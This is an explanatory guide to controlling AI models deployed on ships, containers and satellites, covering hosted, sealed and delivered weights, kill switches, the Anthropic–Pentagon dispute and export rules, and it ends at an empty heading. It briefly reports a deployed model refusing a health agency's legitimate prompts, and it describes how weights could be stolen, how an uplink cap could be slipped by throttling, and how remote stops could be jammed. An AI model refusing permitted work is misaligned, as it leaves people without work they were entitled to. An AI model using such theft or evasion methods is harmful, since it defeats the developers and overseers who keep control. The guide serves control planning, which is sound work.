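# Keeping control of AI models deployed off-grid or over satellite links

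## What changes when a model leaves the data centre

Off-grid AI deployment means running a trained AI model on hardware outside a conventional data centre, such as in a shipping container, on a ship, mining vehicle or floating platform, or in orbit. A satellite link is often the only connection between that hardware and the people responsible for it. Armed forces, oil companies and mines want these systems because they collect data far from any data centre and because long-distance links can fail when they are needed. Distance also makes the systems hard to control. The people responsible still have to protect the model from theft, know where it is, see what it is used for and be able to stop it, even though they will have no contact with it for part of the time.

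Controlling a model mostly means controlling a file. The file holds the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill 1 terabyte (TB). Anyone with a usable copy and enough hardware can run the model without the consent of its *developer*, the organisation that trained it. Running a model is called *inference*. The hardware takes in a request and computes the reply one *token* at a time. A token is a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. Inference doesn't wear out the weights or require contact with the developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they keep no technical control over these *open weights*.

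In a *hosted deployment*, the weights stay in the developer's or a cloud provider's data centre, and the remote user reaches the model over a link. If the link fails, the user can't reach the model, but the developer loses no control over it. The US military's use of Anthropic's model Claude seems to work roughly this way. Jake Steckler, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, told The Washington Times (2026) that Claude was being integrated into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir data platform, "in a very central location" rather than in a contested area.

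In a *delivered deployment*, someone copies the weights to hardware at the remote site and the model runs there. The *site holder*, the organisation with physical possession of that hardware, can keep working through an outage, but it can also copy the weights. A *sealed deployment* is a delivered deployment that partly protects against this copying. The weights stay encrypted except inside protected hardware, and somebody elsewhere releases the decryption key only after checking what the hardware is and what software it is running.

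### What the building supplies

A data centre provides much of what keeps a hosted model under control, with little effort from the developer. It has guards and locked doors, so anyone trying to steal the weights will probably have to do so over the network. It has a fixed address, so inspectors and court officers know where to go, and it is clear which country's law applies. Its network link is almost always up, so the developer can collect records of use and send corrections.

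Because a data centre has a constant link, a server that stops responding also indicates that something has gone wrong, and a technician on shift checks it. On a ship, the most likely cause is an ordinary outage, and there may be nobody aboard who could tell a fault from tampering. A data centre also has known people who can cut the power, and they work for a company that has a contract with the developer and that a government can serve with an order.

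The site holder can have very good reasons for leaving all this behind. A data centre at a fixed address is a target, and The Washington Times reported that Iranian forces had attacked large permanent data centres in the Middle East in the months before July 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *AWS, Anduril debut new tactical data center offering* (2026), Tom Keane, a senior vice president at the defence company Anduril, told reporters that commercial infrastructure can come under attack or become unavailable, and that customers in the field want their data near them. Steckler said that armed forces that rely on the cloud can't expect to operate continuously where an enemy is jamming communications. If a developer insists on hosting the model, such a customer has to accept that it may lose access when it most needs the model.

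### Where models are going, and how far they have got

Company announcements in this field tend to make it unclear whether a system is already running or only for sale, so this section discusses each kind of site separately.

Among containers, Anduril's Menace-I has the longest operating record, though the figures come from Anduril. ExecutiveBiz's *Anduril Selected as AWS Preferred Edge Provider for Defense* (2026) describes it as a computing shelter that two non-specialists can set up in under ten minutes and that can travel by truck, rail or aircraft, or slung under a helicopter. Anduril counts more than 50,000 operational hours over three years, the equivalent of about two units running around the clock. On 30 June 2026, Anduril and Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched a version with AWS Outposts, racks that run Amazon's cloud tools locally, and put it on the Pentagon's cloud marketplace.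 Keane said that customers in the Middle East were already deploying Menace-I, but he was referring to the shelter, not the new version with Outposts.

The status of the Palantir and Armada containers is less clear. TechRadar's *Palantir debuts 'war' data center in a container* (2026) reports that the two companies are beginning to deploy shipping-container data centres for combat zones, built around Nvidia's B300 AI chips, and that there is no public independent verification of their battlefield performance. Yet on 1 October 2026 Palantir and Armada announced a partnership under which Palantir will validate and integrate its software on Armada's containers, which Armada calls Galleons. Probably some containers are in the field while the standard product is still in preparation. Armada's largest model, the 10-megawatt Orion, is at an even earlier stage. Armada (2026) launched it in August,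 with delivery some months after a customer pays a deposit.

The strongest example at sea is a test. Armada (2025) ran a Galleon container ashore and then aboard a US Navy warship during UNITAS 2025, a multinational naval exercise, and listed the crew of the USS Cooperstown among its partners. The container hosted Microsoft servers and processed data from robotic vehicles and other sensors, but Armada does not mention a language model. Anduril also told The Washington Times that the Navy had used Menace aboard ships for mission planning. The commercial examples are mostly offers. In October 2026, the satellite company Orbius (2026) began selling a satellite link and Armada's computing as a single system for ships, mines and energy sites, but it did not name a customer. Another operator, SES, lists a similar managed service for offshore platforms and vessels. Armada says the Norwegian oil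 company Aker BP has agreed to put a Galleon on an offshore drilling rig, but does not say that it has been installed.

Some mines already have satellite links. At a gold mine in the Murchison region of Western Australia, which has no 4G coverage, a contractor mounted terminals for SpaceX's Starlink satellite service on the excavators (two according to Australian Mining, three according to Engineering News' *Haultrax Brings SIC capability to Remote WA Mine with Starlink First*). Each excavator broadcasts Wi-Fi, and haul trucks upload their operating data in the few minutes they spend being loaded. This system carries fleet data and doesn't involve an AI model. ITWeb's *Welcome to the new edge* describes a separate 2025 proposal to mine operators, in which a Galleon runs AI models on site and only the most important metadata goes out over Starlink.

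Panthalassa, a company in Oregon, is building floating data centres for the open ocean. Its Ocean 3 is a 170-foot steel vessel that floats upright. Waves drive seawater up a pipe into a reservoir, and the water then spins a turbine that generates about 30 kilowatts. The vessel steers itself, without an anchor or tether, and carries graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. According to ITPro's *‘Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier’*, it will run inference aboard and send only the resulting tokens to land by satellite, which makes it a nearly pure example of a delivered deployment. Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific* reported that the vessel was still in final checks at Everett, Washington, late in 2026. The company's 2021 and 2024 prototypes had tested power generation and onboard computing. It plans its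 first commercial unit, at about 200 kilowatts, for 2027.

These are small machines. Armada quotes up to 2,880 GPUs for its 10-megawatt Orion, which works out to roughly 3.5 kilowatts per GPU. At that ratio, Ocean 3 could power eight or nine GPUs. That is still enough to matter, because a single well-equipped server can run a very capable model.

Computing satellites are the hardest case to assess. The US Federal Communications Commission has approved SpaceX's, but approval doesn't show that a model is running in orbit. *Orbital data centers?*, from the trade outlet DCD, criticises the "marketing pageantry" around space innovation but accepts that strategic priorities may be firming up demand. Neither thieves nor inspectors can easily reach hardware in orbit, so every control that depends on a visit is lost and the rest have to work over the radio link.

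The only models named in public accounts of these sites are open ones, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, not developers' unpublished frontier models. Armada advertises a marketplace of "open and commercial models" for its containers, so demand for closed models is probably coming. In many current systems, though, the model's developer gave up technical control before the container left the factory.

### Off-grid power, off-grid communications and isolation

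Palantir and Armada sell their system as "on-grid, off-grid, or fully air-gapped" (with no connection to outside networks). The three terms describe separate properties, not points on one scale of remoteness, and a site can have any of them without the others.

A data centre on the power grid has an electricity company, whose meter gives a rough idea of how much computing goes on and whose breaker lets an outsider cut the power. Going off-grid removes both but doesn't affect the communications link. Panthalassa's vessels make their own power, but the company plans to sell tokens, and a vessel that can't transmit can't sell any. The company therefore has a commercial motive to keep its vessels connected, even if no developer or regulator requires it.

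A model off the ground network relies on a satellite link instead of a cable. The link has less bandwidth and drops out more often. It also brings in a satellite operator, which has to know roughly where its terminals are to serve them and can shut one off. A mine with a diesel generator and a Starlink terminal is therefore easier for outsiders to watch than its remoteness suggests.

Full isolation removes the link, so a distant party can no longer remotely see how people use the model, correct it or withdraw permission to run it. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an arrangement of this kind, in which US agencies run customised Nemotron models on isolated systems and keep the resulting weights. Such a system may well sit in a guarded government building on mains power, in which case it loses only the link and still has physical security, a fixed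 address and staff. The same software in a desert container with its own generator has none of these unless the site holder provides them.

Customers pay for isolation. Armada advertises "Fully sovereign compute that doesn't phone home" to federal buyers. Such isolation guarantees an agency that its secrets will stay private, but a developer that has promised its own government to watch for misuse loses its main means of doing so.

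Operators can also isolate a system on purpose. TechRadar describes the Palantir containers as able to work without a constant cloud connection and to disconnect entirely from external networks when security requires it. A commander could therefore isolate a system that was approved as a linked deployment. Anyone assessing such a site should ask who can make that change and whether anyone outside could tell it from an outage.

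### Who holds which lever

Several organisations each have partial control over a remote model. The table lists what each can do and the limits of its control. The chip maker's entry includes *remote attestation*, in which hardware produces a signed statement of what it is and what software it is running, so that someone elsewhere can check it.

| Party | What it can do | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
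| Developer | Decide whether to supply the model and on what terms; close the account in a hosted deployment; withhold the key in a sealed one | Has only contract and law once the site holder has a readable copy, and often not even a contract with open weights |
| Site holder | Cut the power, disconnect the antenna, move the machine or open it | Cannot read sealed weights for as long as the hardware protection holds |
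| Chip maker | Vouch for genuine chips through remote attestation; issue firmware or stop issuing it | Normally sees nothing of how an owner uses a chip, and needs some channel to reach it |
| Satellite operator | Locate the terminal, measure its traffic, end the service | Cannot stop a model that runs locally, and loses all hold if the site changes operator |
| Government | Grant or refuse export and radio licences; inspect and seize | Has to find the system first, and on foreign soil needs another state's help |

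One company may fill several rows. Nvidia made both the chips and the Nemotron weights in the Palantir systems, so it is chip maker and developer. In orbit, the satellite operator may also be the site holder. Orbius promises its customers "one accountable partner" for the network and the computing, which simplifies the contract but also means that one organisation's mistake or dishonesty can disable two levers together. Anyone planning a deployment would benefit from writing actual names into the first column early on and counting the different ones.

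Some rows can end up nearly empty by design. Palantir and Armada state that the customer owns the whole stack and that Armada's software relies on no external cloud, "including any operated by Armada", so the supplier has deliberately left itself no access. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that sovereignty means owning the weights, the data and the hardware, and that it cannot be rented. The argument is strong from the site holder's side, because a foreign government may be able to order a foreign company to use any control it keeps over the model. But this arrangement leaves the site holder as the only party able to stop the model if it misbehaves or if the site holder's own staff misuse it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the model and the site holder, not on any feature of the container.

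### A research vessel as a worked example

A hypothetical example with numbers makes these trade-offs easier to judge. A research vessel spends most of the year at sea. Its only connection to shore is a satellite terminal, and its computer room can run a large model.

| Property of the vessel | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of the model's weights | 1 TB |
| Output of the model | 1,000 tokens a second |
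| Link from ship to shore (up) | 40 megabits a second (Mbit/s) |
| Link from shore to ship (down) | 200 Mbit/s |
| Outages | 50 a year, averaging 2 hours |

The outages total 100 hours a year, a little over 1% of the time, and one begins about every seven days. The connection is good, but a model on board that keeps running at full rate through an average outage produces 7.2 million tokens before anyone ashore can see any of them.

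The time to move the weights follows from their size. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it off the ship over the uplink takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (4 × 10⁷ bits per second) = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

Loading a full replacement over the downlink takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (2 × 10⁸ bits per second) = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours.

Both figures are for a transfer that uses the whole link, and they exclude network protocol overhead. If the crew and the instruments take half the downlink, downloading the replacement takes 22 hours. Outages are unlikely to add much delay. If they occur at random, the chance that at least one begins is about 25% during the upload and about 6% during the download, and each outage delays a transfer that can resume where it stopped by only a couple of hours.

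Stealing the weights over the network would saturate the uplink for 2.3 days, and the whole ship would notice the slow connection. A thief could make this less noticeable by using a tenth of the link for 23 days. Compressing the weights to half a byte each first would halve either time, with some loss of quality. Ordinary use needs far less bandwidth. A thousand tokens a second, at about four bytes each, comes to 32 kilobits a second, less than a thousandth of the uplink. If the ship's equipment let through only text at that rate, moving 1 TB would take nearly eight years. Limiting the uplink would not stop someone in the computer room from copying readable weights to a portable drive, which would take about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second.

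The link speeds are assumptions, and a real project should replace them early, preferably with measured speeds rather than advertised ones. SES and Orbius both sell to ships, but neither quotes a speed in its public offer. A vessel's actual speed will depend on its service plan, its antenna, the weather and the number of other users under the same satellite. The transfer time in days is about 93 times the size in terabytes, divided by the speed in Mbit/s. Copying a one-terabyte model over the uplink therefore takes more than nine days at 10 Mbit/s and 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s. A downlink of 50 Mbit/s increases the time needed to send a replacement to almost two days. To assess the risk of theft, a planner should use the fastest uplink the terminal can reach. If the plan relies on sending a replacement remotely, the estimate should use the slowest downlink the crew has seen.

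Small transfers are still quick. A 32-byte decryption key or a command to stop takes a fraction of a second, and a 1-gigabyte correction to the model takes 40 seconds at the assumed downlink speed. It therefore makes sense to load the weights in port, encrypted if necessary, and send keys, commands and small corrections by satellite. If the developer finds a fault that only a complete new set of weights can fix, the ship will wait at least 11 hours for it, so someone must decide beforehand whether to keep the faulty model running in the meantime.

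## Deciding whether the weights should leave

Once a site holder has a readable copy of a model's weights, the developer can't reliably get it back. No other step in a remote deployment is as hard to undo, whereas a developer that hosts the model this year can still deliver a copy next year. Whoever plans the deployment should therefore first check whether the site needs the weights at all, since often it needs only the model's answers.

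### Four ways to supply a model

The simplest arrangement is a hosted model that the site reaches by satellite. Text takes so little bandwidth that the link is rarely the limit, but images and raw sensor data can exceed its capacity. The research vessel's 40 Mbit/s uplink can carry at most 432 gigabytes a day, so a hosted model can't analyse any data the ship collects beyond that.

A site can also run a small model locally for easy requests and have on-site software send hard ones to a hosted model. When the link fails, the small model handles every request or the hard ones wait in a queue. A 20-gigabyte model would download to the vessel in about 13 minutes, so the developer can replace the small model at sea.

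This arrangement is difficult for users because they have to deal with two models. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Georgetown University researcher Lauren Kahn raised a related worry that, when the Pentagon replaced Claude, people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. A ship that falls back on its small model 50 times a year would have a milder version of this problem about once a week. The screen should show which model produced each answer, and the crew should practise with the small one while the link is up.

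A sealed deployment puts the full model on site, but the developer or someone acting for it can refuse to release the key again. An unsealed copy is an ordinary readable file that the developer has either supplied under contract or published as open weights.

| Arrangement | See use | Change behaviour | Stop the model | Recall the weights | What the site loses when the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
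| Hosted model over satellite | Yes, within the limits of the privacy terms | Yes, on its own servers | Yes, at once | Nothing to recall | The whole model |
| Small local model, hosted one behind it | Hosted part only, plus any records the site uploads | Hosted part at once; local part by sending a new file | Hosted part only | The strong model never left; the small one stays on site | Quality on hard requests |
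| Sealed deployment | Only through records the system sends | By sending new weights, if the system accepts them | By withholding the next key, so with a delay | Not physically, but the file is useless without a key while the hardware protection holds | Nothing at first; the whole model if permission runs out |
| Unsealed copy | No | Only by offering a new version | No | Only by contract or court order, and not at all with open weights | Updates and outside help |

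### A hosted model withdrawn in one evening

Two events of 2026 show how far apart the top and bottom rows are. The same company was involved in both.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) described the effect as a global kill switch and reported that the withdrawal took only hours.

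The two sides still disagree about whether the order was justified. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

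Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the government let around 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again a few days before the end of June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* describes new classifiers added to Fable 5, which are small automated systems that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Anthropic admitted that they might also flag harmless requests more often. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in early June would therefore have had to test it again in July.

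This episode demonstrated very strong control. One company acting on one letter stopped two models worldwide in an evening and later changed how they behaved for every user. The control was also very crude. A vessel relying on Fable 5 would have lost it for about 18 days, even if the crew were American. That is more than 400 hours, over four times the vessel's outages for a whole year. Anyone who chooses a hosted model because the satellite link is good should therefore plan for withdrawal as well as outages. The June order did leave Anthropic's other models running, so a ship whose software could switch to an older one would have lost little except quality.

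If customers had held unsealed copies of Fable 5, Anthropic could only have asked them to stop using them. Each sealed copy would have kept running until its permission next came up for renewal.

### Claude on classified networks

The Pentagon's use of Claude shows how little a developer controls when somebody else runs the servers. Military users reach Claude over a network, as they would a hosted model, but Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, and it can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't intervene. Anthropic's policy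 for military customers forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

Anthropic is in the bottom row of the table, even though the model sits on a well-protected government network. Anyone assessing a "hosted" deployment should therefore ask who administers the server. If the customer or the customer's contractor does, the developer has delivered the model.

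These details became public because of a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied that it couldn't, and that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'" Newsday reported that in an April filing the company told a federal appeals court it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on classified networks.

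The government did not rebut this evidence. Michael's sworn statement of 17 March still warned that Anthropic might shut off access during an operation, but his statement of 24 March discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling the California court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They said the department feared that Anthropic might supply a poisoned new version.

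### Updates as a form of control

A deployed copy of Claude is static, and Anthropic can't patch it the way a software company patches an operating system. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the customer then has to install in place of the old one. Each replacement reflects its developer's decisions about what the model will and won't do. A customer that needs the newest model therefore depends on the developer, even if the developer can't access the copy already installed.

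Judge Gregory Katsas of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit addressed this point at a hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, he said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one everyone knew the military would need in three months, because AI would be totally different by then.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Judge Katsas answered the kill-switch argument by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that any person may manipulate a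 product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

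Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", she concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a supplier openly stating and enforcing its restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

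The California court had reached the opposite result on 27 August, under the other law. That law refers to an adversary who may sabotage a system, and Judge Rita Lin found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also noted that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update if they wanted to, so the concern wasn't specific to Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that law's narrower definition.

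Neither ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

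For someone planning a remote site, the technical facts matter more than the legal outcome. The two courts' accounts of those facts are compatible. Anthropic can't stop the copy the Pentagon already has, but it does shape the one the Pentagon will want next. How much power that gives a developer depends on how quickly the old model stops being good enough. A mine that uses a model to write maintenance reports could probably keep the same one for years, while a unit defending networks against attackers who have the latest models will need a replacement sooner.

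The site holder also has some defences. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. Lin noted that the government never explained in its record why this testing would miss a hidden bias. A reasonable answer is that testers can only try the situations they think of, but the same problem affects every large model from every supplier. A site holder can keep the previous version installed until the new one has proved reliable, and have a second supplier's model ready. On the vessel, a full replacement takes 11 hours to download or has to wait for the next port call, so the operator has plenty of time to refuse it.

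### Who should be able to stop the model

The best argument for leaving the developer a way to stop a model is that serious flaws are discovered after release. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. Because Anthropic ran the model itself, it could deploy a fix for every user at once. If customers had held copies, each of them would have had to install the fix, and anyone who wanted to misuse the model would have kept the old version.

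Developers also tend to know more than their customers about where a model fails. In an email to Michael, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company's proposed limits came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and weren't meant to second-guess military expertise. The public also has an interest in developers keeping control. Shortly before the June letter, Amodei had argued that governments should be able to block the deployment of a frontier model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. A government can use that power quickly only if the developer can still control the deployed copies. Once thousands of site holders have readable copies, officials would have to find and visit each holder.

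If somebody outside the site keeps control of the model, they may use that control at the worst possible moment for the site holder. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Accountability is also a concern, because voters can remove a government that fights a war badly but not a software supplier. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the only group to file a brief for the government in that case, objects to a company embedding itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

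This objection is stronger for remote deployments. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. A ship whose link is down can't make that call. An enemy could also shut the model down by stealing the credentials that trigger a remote stop, or by jamming the link until the model's permission to run expires.

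A developer's controls can get in the way even when the developer means no harm. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A public health agency can call its supplier, but an expedition at sea with the same problem might lose days of work.

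The June order also bears out the worry that a foreign government could use a supplier's controls. A navy or mining company outside the US that lets an American developer stop its model remotely is in effect letting the US Commerce Department do so too.

The case for refusing is strongest where an interruption could kill people and a state is already accountable for the operation. It is much weaker for a mine or a survey ship, which would mostly lose working time and can keep a second model in reserve. The developer doesn't always need to be able to stop the model instantly. It gets most of the protection it wants if it can decline to renew permission on dates both sides know in advance, and the site holder can plan around those dates. This compromise requires a sealed deployment, which is expensive to build and run, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what the seal protects.

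### Whether sealing is worth it when open models are close behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If that is right, someone who steals a closed model on its release day gets about a four-month head start over people who wait for a comparable free download. The most serious objection to sealing is therefore that the site holder pays for special hardware and accepts that the model may lapse, all to protect the world from a theft that would stop mattering within a year.

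A planner can estimate how long the seal will be useful by subtracting the model's age at loading from the lag between closed and open models. A ship that loads a closed model one month after release has about three months before open models catch up. On a twelve-month voyage, the seal would protect a model comparable to free open ones for the other nine months. If the ship loads a new model at every port call, say every three months, the seal always protects a recent model.

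Anthropic made a similar argument in June, saying that restricting Fable 5 did little good when other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Restricting a model is useful only to the extent that it is more capable than the best unrestricted model.

Sealing may still be worthwhile. The four-month figure describes general capability, and the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be much longer or shorter. The gap also depends on open developers continuing to publish their best models, which nobody has promised. Even a four-month lead can be very valuable. Anthropic first released Mythos to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. If someone had stolen a copy in the first month, the partners would have lost most of that head start.

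A model's commercial value also outlasts its technical lead. A thief could sell access to a well-known model, study it to build a competitor or retrain it to remove its safeguards. These losses fall mainly on the developer, so the developer should expect to bear much of the cost of preventing them. When the model is no better than a free one, a site holder who pays for a seal is protecting the developer's business.

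Sealing therefore seems worthwhile while a model is clearly ahead of the open ones in a dangerous skill. For an older or weaker model, an open alternative does the same work for the site holder with fewer ways to fail. It also avoids much of the dependence on updates that worried the D.C. Circuit. Open weights also reflect their developer's choices, but the site holder can retrain them, as US agencies do with the customised Nemotron models on their isolated systems.

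### A rule by capability and consequence

Two questions are enough to decide most cases: how much harm a stolen or misused copy could do beyond what open models already make possible, and what would happen at the site if the model became unavailable, both in an ordinary outage and in a withdrawal lasting weeks.

Developers' published safety frameworks help with the question of harm. They define dangerous levels of capability and the protections a model needs once it reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical. A model at High could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one at Critical could open up new ones. Anthropic similarly distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs its misuse thresholds with recommended levels of security for the weights.

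Protections of this kind generally include secure storage of the weights and safeguards against misuse while the model runs. An unsealed copy leaves both to the site holder. If a developer's framework requires them for a model, handing over an unsealed copy would contradict that framework unless the site holder provides equivalent protection. Developers write these frameworks themselves and can revise them, so the contract should name the edition and level that apply.

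The table below turns this into a rule. "High" and "Critical" stand for the equivalent levels in any developer's framework.

| Capability of the model | If losing it would be an inconvenience | If losing it would endanger people or the whole operation |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger than an open model the site could run | Hosted model or open copy, whichever is cheaper | Open copy on site |
| Stronger than open models, but below High | Hosted model | Local open model with the hosted one behind it; sealed copy if tests show the open model isn't good enough |
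| High | Hosted model | Local open model with the hosted one behind it; sealed copy only where the developer trusts the site holder and guards protect the hardware |
| Critical | Hosted model for vetted users only | Weights stay in the data centre; a local open model handles whatever can't wait |

Armed forces will probably reject the last cell, since a commander facing jamming may be the one who most wants the strongest model. A state can offer protections that a mining company usually can't, such as cleared staff, guarded premises and legal penalties for theft. Anthropic supplied Claude to classified networks under protections of this kind, after the Pentagon had spent 18 months vetting the company for its security clearance. Those protections are tied to a particular place, so a commander who wants the same model in a container at a forward base needs to show that they will exist there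 too.

Suppose the vessel's operator wants a new closed model that its developer rates as High. Research can usually wait two hours, so losing access to the model is an inconvenience, and under the rule the model should be hosted. A sealed copy would add very little. It would keep the strong model running during the year's 100 hours of outages, but the weights would be at sea for all 8,760 hours. The seal also wouldn't protect the ship from another order like the one in June, because the developer would then have to withhold the next key.

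The vessel's computer room can run a large model, however, and leaving it idle would be wasteful. While the ship is in port, the operator can load the best open model that fits. By Epoch's estimate, that model would be about four months behind when loaded. It could take over whenever the hosted model was unavailable, even for weeks. Once a quarter, the crew could test this fallback by cutting off the hosted model for a day without warning the scientists.

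The answer could change if the ship recorded more data than its link could carry. If its cameras recorded 2 TB a day, the uplink could carry little more than a fifth of that, and the rest would never reach the hosted model. The open model on board might be able to pick out the important images so that the ship could send only those. Before the voyage, the operator should run both models on last season's recordings. If the open model misses too much, the operator has good reason to ask for a sealed copy. The developer would then have reason to ask who will be able to get into the computer room.

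## Finding out which laws apply before the system is moved

The research vessel is planned to use a strong hosted model by satellite and carry an open model as a fallback. The operator still has to find out whether it may take the equipment abroad, who can give it orders there, and what duties come with the model's answers. It should find this out long before sailing, because some permits take months.

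Which laws apply depends on nationality, so the example needs a few more facts. Suppose a British institute owns the ship, which is registered in Britain. The computer room holds 16 Nvidia H200 chips with a combined memory of about 2.3 TB, which is plenty for a 1 TB model. The ship is fitted out in Southampton and calls at Singapore and Lisbon, and the institute shares its findings with a Portuguese government agency. A real operator would need a lawyer, who would start by asking for these same facts.

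### Whether moving the chips is an export

American law matters even to a British ship, because US export controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Sending an item out of the US is an export, and taking it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. Changing its user or purpose within the same foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)". Any of these can require a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an advanced foreign-made chip that is subject to the EAR stays subject to them even inside a foreign-made server.

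Whether chips of this class need a licence depends mainly on the destination and on who owns the recipient. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries. They also needed one for any destination if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country, meaning one under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists 22 D:5 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Britain is on neither list, so the institute can take delivery in Southampton without this kind of licence.

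Singapore is harder because a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them to prohibited users. Recipients with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on each transaction, but the British institute doesn't qualify. If a server fails mid-voyage and the supplier sends a replacement to meet the ship in Singapore, the supplier will need a licence, and BIS will decide the application case by case. It would be much easier for the ship to load spares in Southampton.

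It is less clear whether the port call is a reexport. The EAR's definition includes taking an item from one foreign country to another, which on a literal reading covers servers bolted to the deck of a visiting ship. The regulations also treat an item in transit as going to its final destination, but a research ship on a round trip has no final destination except home. General licence exceptions exist for temporary exports and ships' equipment, but National Law Review warns that most exceptions are unavailable under the five-country requirement. The operator should get written advice before the voyage, and should assume that landing a chip in Singapore for repair is a reexport even if keeping it aboard isn't.

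The port state has its own requirements. Customs officers usually treat fixed equipment that stays aboard differently from equipment that comes ashore, so an inventory with serial numbers is useful. The satellite terminal generally needs the coastal state's permission to transmit in its waters. Without permission, the crew may have to switch the terminal off, which would cut their access to the hosted model and prevent anyone ashore from monitoring the local one. Some countries also restrict imports of encryption products, which can affect a sealed deployment. Port states may start asking about the chips too. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

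### When somebody else uses the chips remotely

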